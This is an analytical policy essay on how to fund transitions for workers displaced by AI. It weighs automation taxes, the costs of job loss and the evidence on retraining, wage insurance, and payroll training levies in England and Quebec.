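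The model's treatment of prices is another weakness. Firms in the basic model produce as much after automating as before, so when spending falls, the price falls and buyers get the same goods for less. The model's measure of welfare leaves out this benefit because it only adds up wages and profits in money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that it understates the gains when AI raises output, but the same problem affects the basic version. Part of the loss they identify therefore reaches firms through prices, much like the workers' own loss. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when demand is weak, and no foreign competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

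They do relax several other assumptions. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but neither they nor the entry of new firms removes the problem. More productive AI makes it worse, because each firm automates partly to take customers from its rivals, and they can't all succeed.

According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, though the effect may be too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly. American corporate profits rose in the second quarter of 2026, so the national figures do not show this sign. The model is a reason to watch for the trap and, if it appears, to charge deployers for each job they automate. It gives no special reason to charge the vendor, and its numbers are too hypothetical to set a rate.

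### What optimal-tax theory recommends

Research on optimal taxation usually starts with a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. It holds that a government should not tax the inputs firms use in production, even if its other taxes distort the economy. Instead, the government should let firms produce as efficiently as they can and tax what people earn or consume. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) accordingly recommend that today's economies rely mainly on taxes on earnings and broad taxes on consumption. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), distinguishes AI services that people consume from AI that firms use as productive investment. The insurer's contract is an input to its business, so this reasoning counts against taxing it.

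The theorem assumes the government can tax different types of worker at different rates, even when they earn the same. Rebelo and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, robots replace people in routine jobs and raise the pay of everyone else. If support for people on low incomes is generous, some highly paid workers may choose to work only a few hours so they can collect it too. A tax on robots narrows the pay gap, which makes that choice less attractive and lets the government give routine workers more.

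The best rate in their model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then falls to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before automation became cheap have retired. Later generations can choose other work, and the model's government encourages this by treating those who choose routine jobs less generously. This is a partial defence of charging people for their skills if they enter support work now, knowing what AI can do, but it does not apply to the insurer's existing staff. The model also assumes that people cannot change occupation once they have started work, whereas a retraining scheme is meant to help them do so.

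Costinot and Werning use evidence about how robots affect wages at different income levels to estimate that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT news article about their research. One of the studies they drew on found that each extra industrial robot per 1,000 American workers lowered wages by about 0.4% between 1990 and 2007. The best rate could fall as robots spread, because each additional robot would add less to inequality. Werning called supporters of a steep robot tax "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best rate for AI that answers customers' questions could be different, because it affects different people.

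The best policy may even be to subsidise AI at first and tax it later. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides workers into cognitive and manual. While cognitive workers earn more, AI that competes with them narrows the pay gap and makes redistribution easier, so a subsidy is best. Once AI has cut their pay so much that they begin to consider manual jobs, more AI makes redistribution harder, and a tax is best. Some support workers may already be at that point, but the model treats all cognitive workers as one group and does not give a tax rate.

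These taxes are much smaller than the one in the hypothetical Layoff Trap example. A 5.1% tax on the insurer's €1 million contract comes to €510 for each job replaced, compared with €10,800. The 5.1% rate comes from a model fitted to American data for a broad class of machines, not AI services. The tax is also designed to support redistribution through the rest of the tax system, so there is no reason to expect it to fund transitions alone.

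If the aim is to keep people in work, a government could subsidise wages instead of taxing machines. Marginal Revolution's *Should we tax robots* (2017) points out that employers who face a robot tax might use more natural resources instead of hiring people. A wage subsidy avoids that problem, but the government would have to fund it from another source.

### Whether taxes already favour machines

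A charge on AI looks less like a penalty if the tax system already favours machines over employees. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that American taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of the return to labour, while the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They attributed about half of the decline before the reform to more generous deductions for the falling value of equipment. They calculated that the best rates would be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by 4.02%.

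Those rates would make a separate tax on automation unnecessary. If the existing rates can't change, the paper's best automation tax is 10.15%, so firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. Employment would rise by 1.14%. The tax would save jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper than people, but the insurer would still replace all 100 workers because its AI service cuts the cost of support by two-thirds.

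Michel rejects the premise. Companies deduct wages from their taxable profit in the year they pay them, and since 2025 they have been able to do the same with equipment and research. He regards this as equal treatment, and thinks the 5% figure mainly reflects a failure to account properly for the timing of deductions. He puts the average federal tax rate on labour at 17%, and cites estimates from the mid-20s to the mid-30s for most investment. The only important remaining difference is the employer payroll tax, which Michel argues falls overwhelmingly on workers through lower wages and so doesn't make them more expensive to employ.

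Erik Brynjolfsson disagrees about the practical effect, telling The Wall Street Journal that firms that replace workers with machines pay less total tax than firms that keep the same number of people, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). He suggested that correcting this imbalance could work better than a new tax on computing.

Michel has the stronger case on the insurer's own decision. The insurer rents its AI, so it deducts the €1 million in the same year, as it did wages. Any tax advantage on chips goes first to whoever buys them and reaches the insurer only through a lower price. The remaining tax difference is payroll contributions. Suppose the insurer pays 20% on top of each €30,000 wage, or €6,000. If workers eventually bear 76% of this, as Britain's official forecaster assumes, the contributions add €1,440 to the cost of each job. If workers bear only 60% at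 first, the figure is €2,400. AI saves the insurer €20,000 a job before counting any contributions, so the contributions can't explain its decision.

But Brynjolfsson's point still matters for the public budget, because much of the tax on a worker's pay disappears with the job. Bastani and colleagues model this for the EU, where taxes on labour are higher than taxes on capital. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the budget deficit grows by almost 1% of output if tax rates stay the same. This is because tax revenue rises more slowly than the economy, while people want public services to keep up with it. The deficit grows more where the gap between the two tax rates is wider, and the increase in Slovakia and Greece is over three times that in Luxembourg or the Netherlands. If governments instead held public services at their current level, the deficit would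 fall by 1.5% of output.

That matters for anyone who wants to fund transitions through general taxation, because the model leaves out any rise in unemployment. A government could still find the money by letting public services grow more slowly than the economy, or by raising taxes. This would be harder if foreigners owned the additional machines and software. The deficit would then rise even if public services stayed at their current level, because the country collects no consumption taxes, and sometimes no capital taxes, on income paid abroad.

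## What transitions cost and what retraining achieves

Most of the cost of a worker transition is lost pay. Course fees, the part that individual learning accounts usually cover, are much smaller.

### The bill for one worker

Most of the evidence on job loss comes from the United States, so this example is in dollars. A hypothetical worker earns $50,000 a year until AI replaces her. She needs nine months to retrain and find another job, and loses $37,500 in pay. Her course costs $6,000. The new job pays 10% less than the old one for five years, which costs her another $25,000. The course is about 9% of her $68,500 total cost.

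Her lost wages already account for rent and food during the course, so adding them would count the same money twice. The bill should include extra costs, such as child care during classes and travel to interviews. In the United States, health insurance can be a large extra cost, because people who had cover through their employer must pay the employer's share as well as their own to keep it (Edwards, 2026). If the employer's share was $1,000 a month, nine months would add $9,000, which is more than the price of the course.

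Unemployment benefits move some of the loss from the worker to the public. Most states pay them for up to 26 weeks (Casselman, 2026, *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*), but the worker in the example needs 39. If benefits replaced half her pay for those 26 weeks, she would receive $12,500, a third of what she lost while out of work. Many workers would get less because states cap the weekly amount. Labour experts also told Casselman that the system is unlikely to cover many of those most at risk from AI.

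About $43,500 of the cost comes in the first nine months, and few households can wait long for help. In a 2026 analysis of social insurance, Equitable Growth, a research centre in Washington, notes that 37% of Americans could not cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash.

### What displaced workers have lost in the past

A 10% pay cut may be optimistic for people who lose long-held jobs. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used state records from Pennsylvania through the early 1980s to compare people who left firms during mass layoffs with people who kept their jobs. Five or more years after leaving, workers who had been with their firm for at least six years still earned about 25% less than expected. At that rate, the lasting loss in the example would be $62,500 instead of $25,000.

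Losses also depend on the state of the economy. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up 20 years of lost earnings for American men who had been in their jobs for at least three years. After discounting later losses, men laid off in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone on $50,000, that is $70,000 or $140,000, compared with $62,500 in the example before the course.

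Both studies cover experienced workers, who lose seniority and skills that only their old employer valued. A support worker with a year in the job has less of either to lose. But AI could also make her skills less valuable to every other employer, which closing one steelworks doesn't do.

The losses could also come mostly during recessions. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If AI follows that pattern, many people will be looking for work when few employers are hiring, and governments will have to support them while tax revenue is falling.

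### One million transitions

One million workers with the same experience as the worker in the example would together lose $68.5 billion. That total depends heavily on how long they are out of work and what pay they eventually accept. The cases below assume old pay of $50,000 and a $6,000 course.

| Time without work | Pay in the new job | Cost per worker | Course as a share of cost | Cost for one million workers |
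|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Same as before | $18,500 | 32% | $18.5 billion |
| 9 months | 10% lower for five years | $68,500 | 9% | $68.5 billion |
| 9 months | 25% lower for five years | $106,000 | 6% | $106 billion |
| 18 months | 25% lower for five years | $143,500 | 4% | $143.5 billion |

Each extra month without work adds about $4.2 billion to the total cost, and doubling the price of every course adds $6 billion. A fund that pays only for courses, even all of them, therefore leaves workers with most of the cost in every case, even when they find jobs quickly.

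Voluntary funding is small by comparison. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb to help workers change careers, is starting with more than $500 million. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The money may be enough for the pilot programmes RAISE US plans in four states, but divided among a million workers it comes to $500 each, a twelfth of the cost of a course.

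### How many jobs AI has displaced so far

Nobody has a reliable count of jobs lost to AI. The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs and tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to a Chinese news report on the firm's data, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025. At $68,500 per worker, these transitions would cost about $9.8 billion.

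But employers announced 692,510 cuts overall in the same eleven months, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Unemployment was 4.1% in October (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The cuts blamed on AI are less than 1% of all layoffs and dismissals in the United States, which usually exceed 1.5 million a month by the Labor Department's count.

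A few large announcements can change the monthly figure. In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October. Many were outside the technology industry. Insurers, for example, announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the most on record. Some plans will take years. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and retirements could account for part of that.

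The count can be too high or too low. A company may prefer to blame AI when the real problem is weak sales, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasts employers' explanations with labour data that don't support them. Challenger's figures also miss vacancies that companies never advertise and contractors whose work ends without an announcement. They leave out jobs in other countries, even when an American AI vendor supplies the replacement.

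中财网 reports that studies have not found mass unemployment from AI, though they find that it affects early-career staff more. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* combines measures of AI exposure with an index of how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs, and puts 34.7 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. Of these, 23.9 million have above-average capacity to adapt, while 3.3 million have low capacity. If all 3.3 million had transitions like the one in the example, the cost would be about $226 billion. This isn't a forecast, because exposure only means that AI could do many of a worker's tasks.

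In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) also compare long-term scenarios, with different amounts of growth, inequality and job loss, rather than choosing a single forecast. A fund is hard to design because the current bill could be under $10 billion a year, while a plausible later one is many times larger.

### What retraining has achieved

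Some of the best evidence on retraining comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme that offered training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost work because of foreign trade. Congress let it lapse for new applicants in 2022.

The economist Benjamin Hyman found in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) that approval for the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, though the annual gain had shrunk to nothing by the end. Workers from a factory applied as a group, and a government investigator decided whether trade had cost them their jobs. Investigators were assigned almost at random, and some approved more cases than others, so Hyman could use records for about 300,000 people to compare similar workers whose cases had gone to lenient and strict investigators. He attributes the gain to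 training rather than to the extended unemployment benefits.

A less encouraging 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica compared people in the programme with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and found that participants were still earning less after four years. The studies may differ partly because people earn little while they train and Hyman followed them for longer. Mathematica also couldn't rule out that those who entered the programme had worse prospects from the start.

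Even when training helps, people often don't use it as they planned. *Adjusting to Automation*, by Meyers and Besanko, reports that only 37% of those who trained through TAA found work in the occupation they had trained for. The others may still have learned something useful, but 37% is a poor result for a course meant to lead to a particular job.

Sector-based programmes have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials of American programmes that prepare low-wage workers for industries with better-paid jobs, such as health care and information technology. The programmes screened applicants, taught technical skills and workplace behaviour, and helped people stay on the course and find a job. The trials assigned places at random among suitable applicants, so any later difference in average earnings between those who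 got a place and those who didn't should be due to the programme. Participants' earnings rose by roughly 12% to 34%, mainly because they got better-paid jobs.

A gain at the top of that range would more than reverse the 10% pay cut in the example, but it would be unwise to expect one that large for a million displaced workers. The people in the trials started with low pay and had passed a selection process, while someone who loses a $50,000 job has fewer better-paid jobs within reach. The number of employers who want to hire also limits the number of good training places. If a local hospital needs 50 technicians, training 500 people won't create jobs for the other 450.

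*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines training funded by the main federal workforce programme. The revised version covers 1.9 million training spells between 2012 and 2024 and compares trainees with similar workers who asked for help but received only job-search assistance. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,000 more a quarter than the comparison group before 2020, and $3,000 more in 2022–24. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that customer service representatives were among the most common trainees from these occupations, which makes the result relevant to the insurer's support workers.

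A trainee who gained $3,000 a quarter would recover the cost of a $6,000 course in six months. The comparison isn't randomised, though, and people who choose to train may be more determined than those who only look for work.

Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and less to the growth of courses in skills that complement AI. In the first version of the paper, exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The researchers still estimated that 25% to 40% of occupations were "AI retrainable", meaning that workers in them earned more after moving to more AI-intensive work.

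In the first version, the gains came from the most recent years, when employers were shortest of staff and more willing to hire people from other occupations. In a wave of AI layoffs, more people would apply for each vacancy, so the same course might add much less.

### Choosing a course while AI is improving

A course pays off only for as long as the worker earns more with the new skill than she could have without it. Suppose a course costs $6,000 in fees and takes six months of full-time study, during which she gives up $25,000 in pay. If it then raises her pay by $12,000 a year, in line with the $3,000 a quarter mentioned above, she recovers the total of $31,000 after about two years and seven months.

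AI might learn the new job before then. Assume the gain lasts at least a year, and that after each year there is the same chance p that it disappears for good. Ignoring interest and retirement, the expected gain is:

$12,000 ÷ p

If p is 20%, the expected gain is $60,000 and the course is a good investment. If p is 50%, the expected gain falls to $24,000, which is less than the course costs. A short course that she can take while looking for work costs only the $6,000 fee, so it is still worthwhile at 50%. When AI is improving quickly, it is safer to spend the same budget on short courses, unless an employer has promised a job at the end of a long one.

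People who retrain also start their new occupation as beginners, and AI seems to affect early-career staff most. If a support worker becomes a junior accountant, AI might do the junior work and leave the harder decisions to experienced accountants.

Advice about what to learn is not much help yet. A June 2026 commentary in the Miami Herald quotes a consultancy that recommends "AI fluency" and qualities such as creativity and emotional intelligence. The columnist calls these desirable traits rather than a transition plan. The columnist also finds "learn a trade" incomplete, even though manual work may be less exposed to generative AI. If many people took that advice at once, they would compete for the same jobs.

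Income support doesn't require anyone to predict which occupations will last, and it gives workers time to see which employers are hiring before they commit to a course. For most displaced workers, a fund should therefore secure income first and pay for training when it offers a realistic prospect of a job.

### Insuring the income

Unlike unemployment benefits, wage insurance covers part of the gap between a worker's old and new pay. If it paid half the gap for two years, the worker in the example would receive $2,500 a year, or $5,000 in total. That is a small amount compared with $68,500, but wage insurance can also shorten her time out of work by making the lower wage easier to accept. Taking a $45,000 job one month sooner would earn her $3,750.

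TAA offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compares people just above and just below that age limit and finds that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. It calculates that the scheme paid for itself, because people who work sooner pay more tax and claim less in benefits. Evidence about people around 50 who lost jobs to imports may not apply to a 25-year-old who loses a job to AI.

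The economist Robert Litan has supported wage insurance for years. In *Wage insurance* (Litan, 2016), he presented it as something both American parties could accept, and in a release from Brookings (2016), the think tank where he worked, he called it "targeted and inexpensive". His newer proposal, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026), is a costed plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.

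Any insurance of this kind needs a trigger, a set of benefits and someone to pay the premium. A hypothetical scheme, separate from Litan's, illustrates the amounts. It extends unemployment benefits at half pay from 26 to 39 weeks, which gives the worker in the example another $6,250. It also covers half of her wage gap for two years, or $5,000, and the $6,000 course fee. She receives $29,750 in total, including $12,500 in existing benefits, and bears the other $38,750 herself.

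The new benefits cost $17,250 per worker, or $17.25 billion for a million workers. If the roughly 160 million U.S. workers shared the cost equally, each would pay about $108 a year. Charging Anthropic and OpenAI alone would take about 16% of their combined revenue at the third-quarter rate. The cost would rise if more people claimed the benefits.

Deciding what should trigger aid is harder than calculating its costs and benefits. TAA paid only when an investigator agreed that trade was to blame, and Hyman could run his study because investigators disagreed about similar cases. Deciding whether AI, weak sales or a new manager ended a job would be at least as difficult. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that TAA also missed many of the people it was supposed to help. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*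 rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and recommends unemployment insurance that works whatever causes the shock. This would cost more because it covers more people, but workers wouldn't have to prove why they were dismissed.

A general trigger could also use the unemployment rate. In its *AI Disruption Plan*, Third Way, a centrist American think tank, combines federal wage insurance with benefits that increase automatically when conditions worsen, arguing that retraining alone may not replace lost income. Workers would not have to wait for a new law during a recession. But the increase might not reach the insurer's 100 support workers if AI displaced them while national unemployment was low, so the basic benefit has to be adequate at all times.

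Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* similarly argues that unemployment insurance was not built for lasting changes in the economy, and calls for higher, longer-lasting benefits that are easier to claim. Its later *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of AI job losses does not justify delay. That argument is stronger for measures that would help people after any layoff than for a large fund reserved for AI layoffs, which might collect money for years before many people qualified.

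Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, object that earlier safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions of people idle. More generous benefits give people a reason to spend longer looking for work. *Resilient by Design* replies that research usually finds such effects to be limited, and that they matter less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy. Wage insurance is less open to the objection because people receive it only while they are working, but this also means it doesn't help anyone who can't find a job.

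Anthropic allows for that possibility in a US policy framework that groups proposals by the severity of disruption. The most severe level covers what to do if the link between work and income breaks. Payments to support people between jobs would then have no end date, and the $68,500 example would no longer describe the cost.

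## Training levies on employers

Governments introduced training levies because they believed that employers train too little, since other firms can hire away the people they train. The levies already raise billions a year, which makes them an obvious source of money for people who lose their jobs to AI, although they were created for a different purpose.

### The fear of losing trained staff

Suppose an insurer can send a claims handler on a €5,000 course that makes her €4,000 a year more productive for two years. The course is worth €8,000, so it should go ahead. But if there is an even chance that a competitor will hire her the day she finishes, the insurer can expect only €4,000 of that benefit and won't pay for the course.

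The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that the worker could pay instead, for example by accepting a lower wage while she trains, because she keeps the skill wherever she works. But many workers can't afford to, and banks rarely lend against a future pay rise. Under a levy, the competitor can still hire her, but it has to contribute to training even if it never trains anyone.

How much firms underinvest in training is uncertain. *Étude rétrospective et prospective de la loi favorisant le développement* (2026), a review of Quebec's levy by the research centre CIRANO, concludes that economic theory gives no reason to presume firms there would invest far too little without a law. The argument that firms undertrain because competitors might hire their workers also applies only to workers they want to keep. An insurer about to replace its support staff, for example, does not fear that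 a competitor will hire them.

### Three ways to design a levy

For example, a firm with a payroll of €10 million faces a 1% levy, or €100,000, and already spends €60,000 a year on approved training.

With a shared fund, the firm pays the full €100,000 regardless of what it spends on its own courses. The fund's administrator decides what to buy, such as places at public training centres or courses for jobseekers.

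In a levy-grant system, the firm also pays €100,000 first, but it can then claim money back by submitting evidence of its training. The refund may be partial. South African employers pay 1% of payroll, and since 2013 they have generally got back a fifth of that for filing a training plan and report. Further grants are available for particular programmes.

Under train-or-pay, the firm adds up its own training costs and pays only the €40,000 shortfall.

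| Design | Firm pays in | Firm gets back | Left for others | Firm's total cost, including its own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | €100,000 | Nothing directly | €100,000 | €160,000 |
| Levy-grant with full refunds | €100,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 | €100,000 |
| Train-or-pay | €40,000 | Nothing | €40,000 | €100,000 |

A levy-grant system needs staff to assess claims, while train-or-pay relies mainly on firms' own records. *Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?* (Dostie, 2012) cites an earlier review that lists low running costs among the advantages of train-or-pay, and high deadweight and possibly poor training among its drawbacks.

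Full refunds and train-or-pay both give the firm a strong reason to spend another €40,000 on training, because it would lose that money anyway, but no reason to spend more than €100,000. The more firms spend on training their own staff, the less money they leave for anyone else. In Quebec, which uses train-or-pay, 1,169 firms spent less than required in 2004 and paid in a total of only C$14.6 million.

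### Where England's levy money goes

The United Kingdom has charged an Apprenticeship Levy since 2017. Employers pay 0.5% of their annual pay bill above £3 million, so one with a pay bill of £10 million owes £35,000. Through an online account, an employer in England can spend what it has paid for its English staff on approved apprenticeships, which are jobs that combine work with training. Smaller employers pay no levy but can get public money for apprentices. In 2024-25, levy payers used £1,979 million and other employers used £742 million, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026).

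Levy revenue goes into the government's general funds, and ministers set the English training budget separately (UK Parliament, *Apprenticeship Levy*, 2026), so the balances in these accounts are not savings. By October 2026, employers' balances had reached about £6.7 billion, more than twice that year's budget of £3.3 billion. If employers had all tried to spend their balances at once, the training budget would have run out.

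Figures for "unspent" levy money are easy to misread. More than £3.3 billion had expired in employers' accounts since 2019, but part of it had paid for other costs of the system, such as English and maths teaching. FE Week's *DfE forced to finally reveal true amount of apprenticeship funding returned* describes a Financial Times report that wrongly said the full amount had gone back to the Treasury.

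However, the Treasury keeps some of the revenue. The table combines the spending figures from the first ministerial answer with a Treasury estimate of funding for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which Parallel Parliament's *Apprentices* (2025) reproduces.

| Financial year | UK levy receipts | Funding for devolved governments | English spending | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017-18 | £2,271m | £425m | £1,586m | £260m |
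| 2020-21 | £2,910m | £460m | £1,863m | £587m |
| 2022-23 | £3,580m | £480m | £2,458m | £642m |
| 2024-25 | £4,100m | £550m | £2,769m | £781m |
| All eight years, 2017-25 | £25,426m | £3,775m | £17,297m | £4,354m |

About 17% of the levy's receipts over eight years went to neither English apprenticeships nor the devolved governments. In the first four years, this was mainly because employers left about £2.1 billion of the English budget unused. Since then, employers have used almost the whole budget, but ministers have set it well below receipts.

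For 2026-27, FE Week, a newspaper for the English further education sector, puts the remainder at about £700 million out of £4.5 billion. At £5,000 a course, that would pay to train 140,000 people. But the money is part of the general revenue that also pays for hospitals and unemployment benefits, so a government that redirected it would have to cut something else or borrow.

### The 2026 reform

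In 2026, the government turned the apprenticeship levy into the Growth and Skills Levy, changing how employers could use the money. The 2025 Budget had left the rate and threshold the same, according to *Apprenticeship levy unchanged*, a note from the accountants' association ACCA.

Since April 2026, employers have been able to use their levy accounts to pay for "apprenticeship units", short courses for existing employees. According to *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), a government factsheet, the units take 30 to 140 hours over up to 16 weeks. The ten subjects include three courses for people leading AI adoption, as well as welding and solar panel installation. Someone whose job is changing could finish a unit in weeks, whereas an apprenticeship takes months or years.

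Other changes took effect in August. New money in an employer's account now expires after 12 months instead of 24, and the government no longer adds 10% to it. An employer that has used up its account must pay 25% of the cost of training a new apprentice aged 25 or over, up from 5%. On a £10,000 apprenticeship, its share rises from £500 to £2,500. The Department for Education's *Changes to apprenticeship levy funding* explains that the aim is to bring account balances closer to the actual budget.

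The shorter deadline may push employers to train sooner, but it could also lead them to buy whatever course is available before the money expires. The deadline doesn't by itself add to the budget.

Most of the reform favours young people. The government now pays the full training cost for new apprentices under 25, and it has withdrawn funding from 16 types of apprenticeship, including those for team leaders and operations managers. It argued that employers used some apprenticeships mainly to develop established staff aged 25 and over. Favouring young people is reasonable for a youth employment policy, but many people displaced by AI will be in that group of established staff.

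### What the levy added in England

*The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes* (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Centre for Vocational Education Research, compared firms that paid the levy with firms that didn't. It matched training records to business records and measured new apprentices as a share of each firm's staff in 2015/16 and 2018/19. If this share changed more at firms that paid the levy than at similar firms that didn't, the difference might be due to the levy.

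Firms large enough to pay the levy differ from smaller ones in many ways, so the fairest comparison was near the £3 million pay-bill threshold. The researchers compared about 3,360 levy payers with pay bills of up to £8 million to similar firms drawn from about 55,200 that paid no levy. Relative to those firms, levy payers' apprentice starts rose by 0.2% of staff at each of the intermediate and advanced levels and by 0.1% at higher levels. Together, these increases amount to one more apprentice a year in a firm with 200 employees.

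Firms in both groups started fewer intermediate and advanced apprentices than before, but levy payers cut back less. Nationally, starts fell from about 500,000 a year before the levy to 390,000 in 2018/19. The mix also shifted towards higher levels. The share of starts at the intermediate level, the lowest, fell from as much as 60% to 37%, while the share at levels above advanced rose from 4% to 19%. This shift was stronger among levy payers, though other apprenticeship reforms at the time may have caused part of it.

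When apprenticeships shift to higher levels, the same budget pays for fewer people. FE Week's *Apprenticeship budget top up piles cost pressure on ministers* reports that starts later stayed flat for four years while growth in expensive higher-level apprenticeships pushed up costs. The shift also tends to help people who already have good qualifications, and they don't usually face the hardest transitions.

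Patrignani and colleagues found no sign that levy payers cut other training to make room for apprenticeships. But they used records of publicly funded courses, so they would probably have missed a firm that replaced a private course it was paying for with an apprenticeship for the same staff.

Limited public funding may also have distorted the comparison. Smaller employers depended on it, and some may have been unable to get funding for apprentices they wanted. If so, part of the gap between the two groups came from small firms training less than they wanted to, and the levy added less training than the figures suggest. The researchers call the evidence "strongly suggestive" of a positive effect on starts, which seems fair for higher-level apprenticeships but too strong for training as a whole.

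### Thirty years of Quebec's 1% rule

Quebec passed a train-or-pay law in 1995. Employers above a certain size must spend at least 1% of payroll on training or pay the shortfall into a fund. The province has twice exempted smaller employers, which let researchers see what firms did once the obligation ended.

In 2004, the government raised the payroll threshold from C$250,000 to C$1 million, and the number of firms covered fell from 37,346 to 10,832. Dostie compared the newly exempt workplaces with smaller and larger ones in Quebec, and then with workplaces of the same sizes in neighbouring Ontario, where the rules hadn't changed. The share of staff who received classroom training fell by about 7 percentage points, while the share who received on-the-job training from a colleague or supervisor rose by about 11. He concluded that the law had changed the type of training without increasing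 the total.

That conclusion depends on the measure of training. Dostie counted the workers who received training, not their hours, so an afternoon with a supervisor counts the same as a week-long course. A structured course could be worth more to a worker who may soon need another employer, particularly if it leads to a certificate.

The threshold rose again in 2015, to C$2 million. *Rapport d’évaluation* (Savard and Blais, 2020), written for Quebec's employment ministry, compares newly exempt employers with others using surveys covering 2014 and 2018. The exempt employers became 14 to 17 percentage points less likely to offer any structured training. This is a large effect, but the surveys didn't measure informal learning, so they can't show whether firms again replaced courses with on-the-job training.

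The two studies agree that the law leads firms to organise more formal training. Dostie, Merrigan and Dufour (2026) agree in *Quebec’s 1% Act at 30*, but add that the law's effectiveness is still hard to judge because data are lacking. Three decades after the law took effect, the CIRANO review found no studies of whether the training was good or made firms more productive.

About 90% of covered employers meet the 1% requirement, according to *Avis en faveur d’une réforme de la Loi favorisant le développement* (2025), a brief from the Ordre des CRHA, Quebec's association of human resources professionals. But people the association interviewed described the law mainly as an administrative exercise, so high compliance doesn't settle whether the law works either. Evidence could become even scarcer, because a 2026 bill proposed ending the report on the law that the government produces every five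 years.

Among Quebec employers that trained staff in 2018, 18.4% said in the ministry's survey that training had helped them avoid layoffs. The employers were judging their own decisions, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that levy-backed training can sometimes prevent a transition by preparing a worker for another job in the same firm.

### Who bears a payroll levy

On the standard account, workers eventually bear most of a payroll charge, usually through smaller pay rises. A firm that owes an extra 0.5% of payroll can recover it by raising pay by 2.5% instead of 3%.

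How much wages absorb may depend on what workers get in return. In a model that Bozio, Breda and Grenet (2019), in *Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Social Security Contributions?*, use to study employer charges, the share that comes out of the affected workers' pay is roughly:

(σ + η × q) ÷ (σ + η)

Here σ measures how easily firms can replace workers covered by the charge with workers who aren't, η measures how strongly people's willingness to work responds to pay, and q is the value workers place on each euro of contributions. If σ is 2 and η is 0.5, workers who see no benefit (q = 0) bear 80% of the charge. If they value the benefit as much as cash (q = 1), they bear all of it, because they accept lower pay in exchange for the benefit.

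The researchers tested this on three increases in French employer contributions, comparing people just above and just below the pay level at which the higher rates began. When the contributions bought workers a larger pension, wages absorbed close to 100% of the cost. When they brought workers little or nothing, wages absorbed 6% in one case and 21% in the other after five to six years, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Across earlier studies from several countries, wages absorbed an average of 103% of the cost when workers received a clear benefit and 15% when they did not. In *Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Payroll Taxes?*, Bozio, Breda and colleagues later found the same pattern across six French reforms.

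A training levy gives most workers no personal entitlement, so these results suggest that employers may bear more of its cost than the standard account predicts. But the results come from comparing workers for whom employers paid a higher charge with similar workers for whom they didn't. Employers may dislike paying the two groups differently and spread the cost across all workers' wages, which this comparison would miss.

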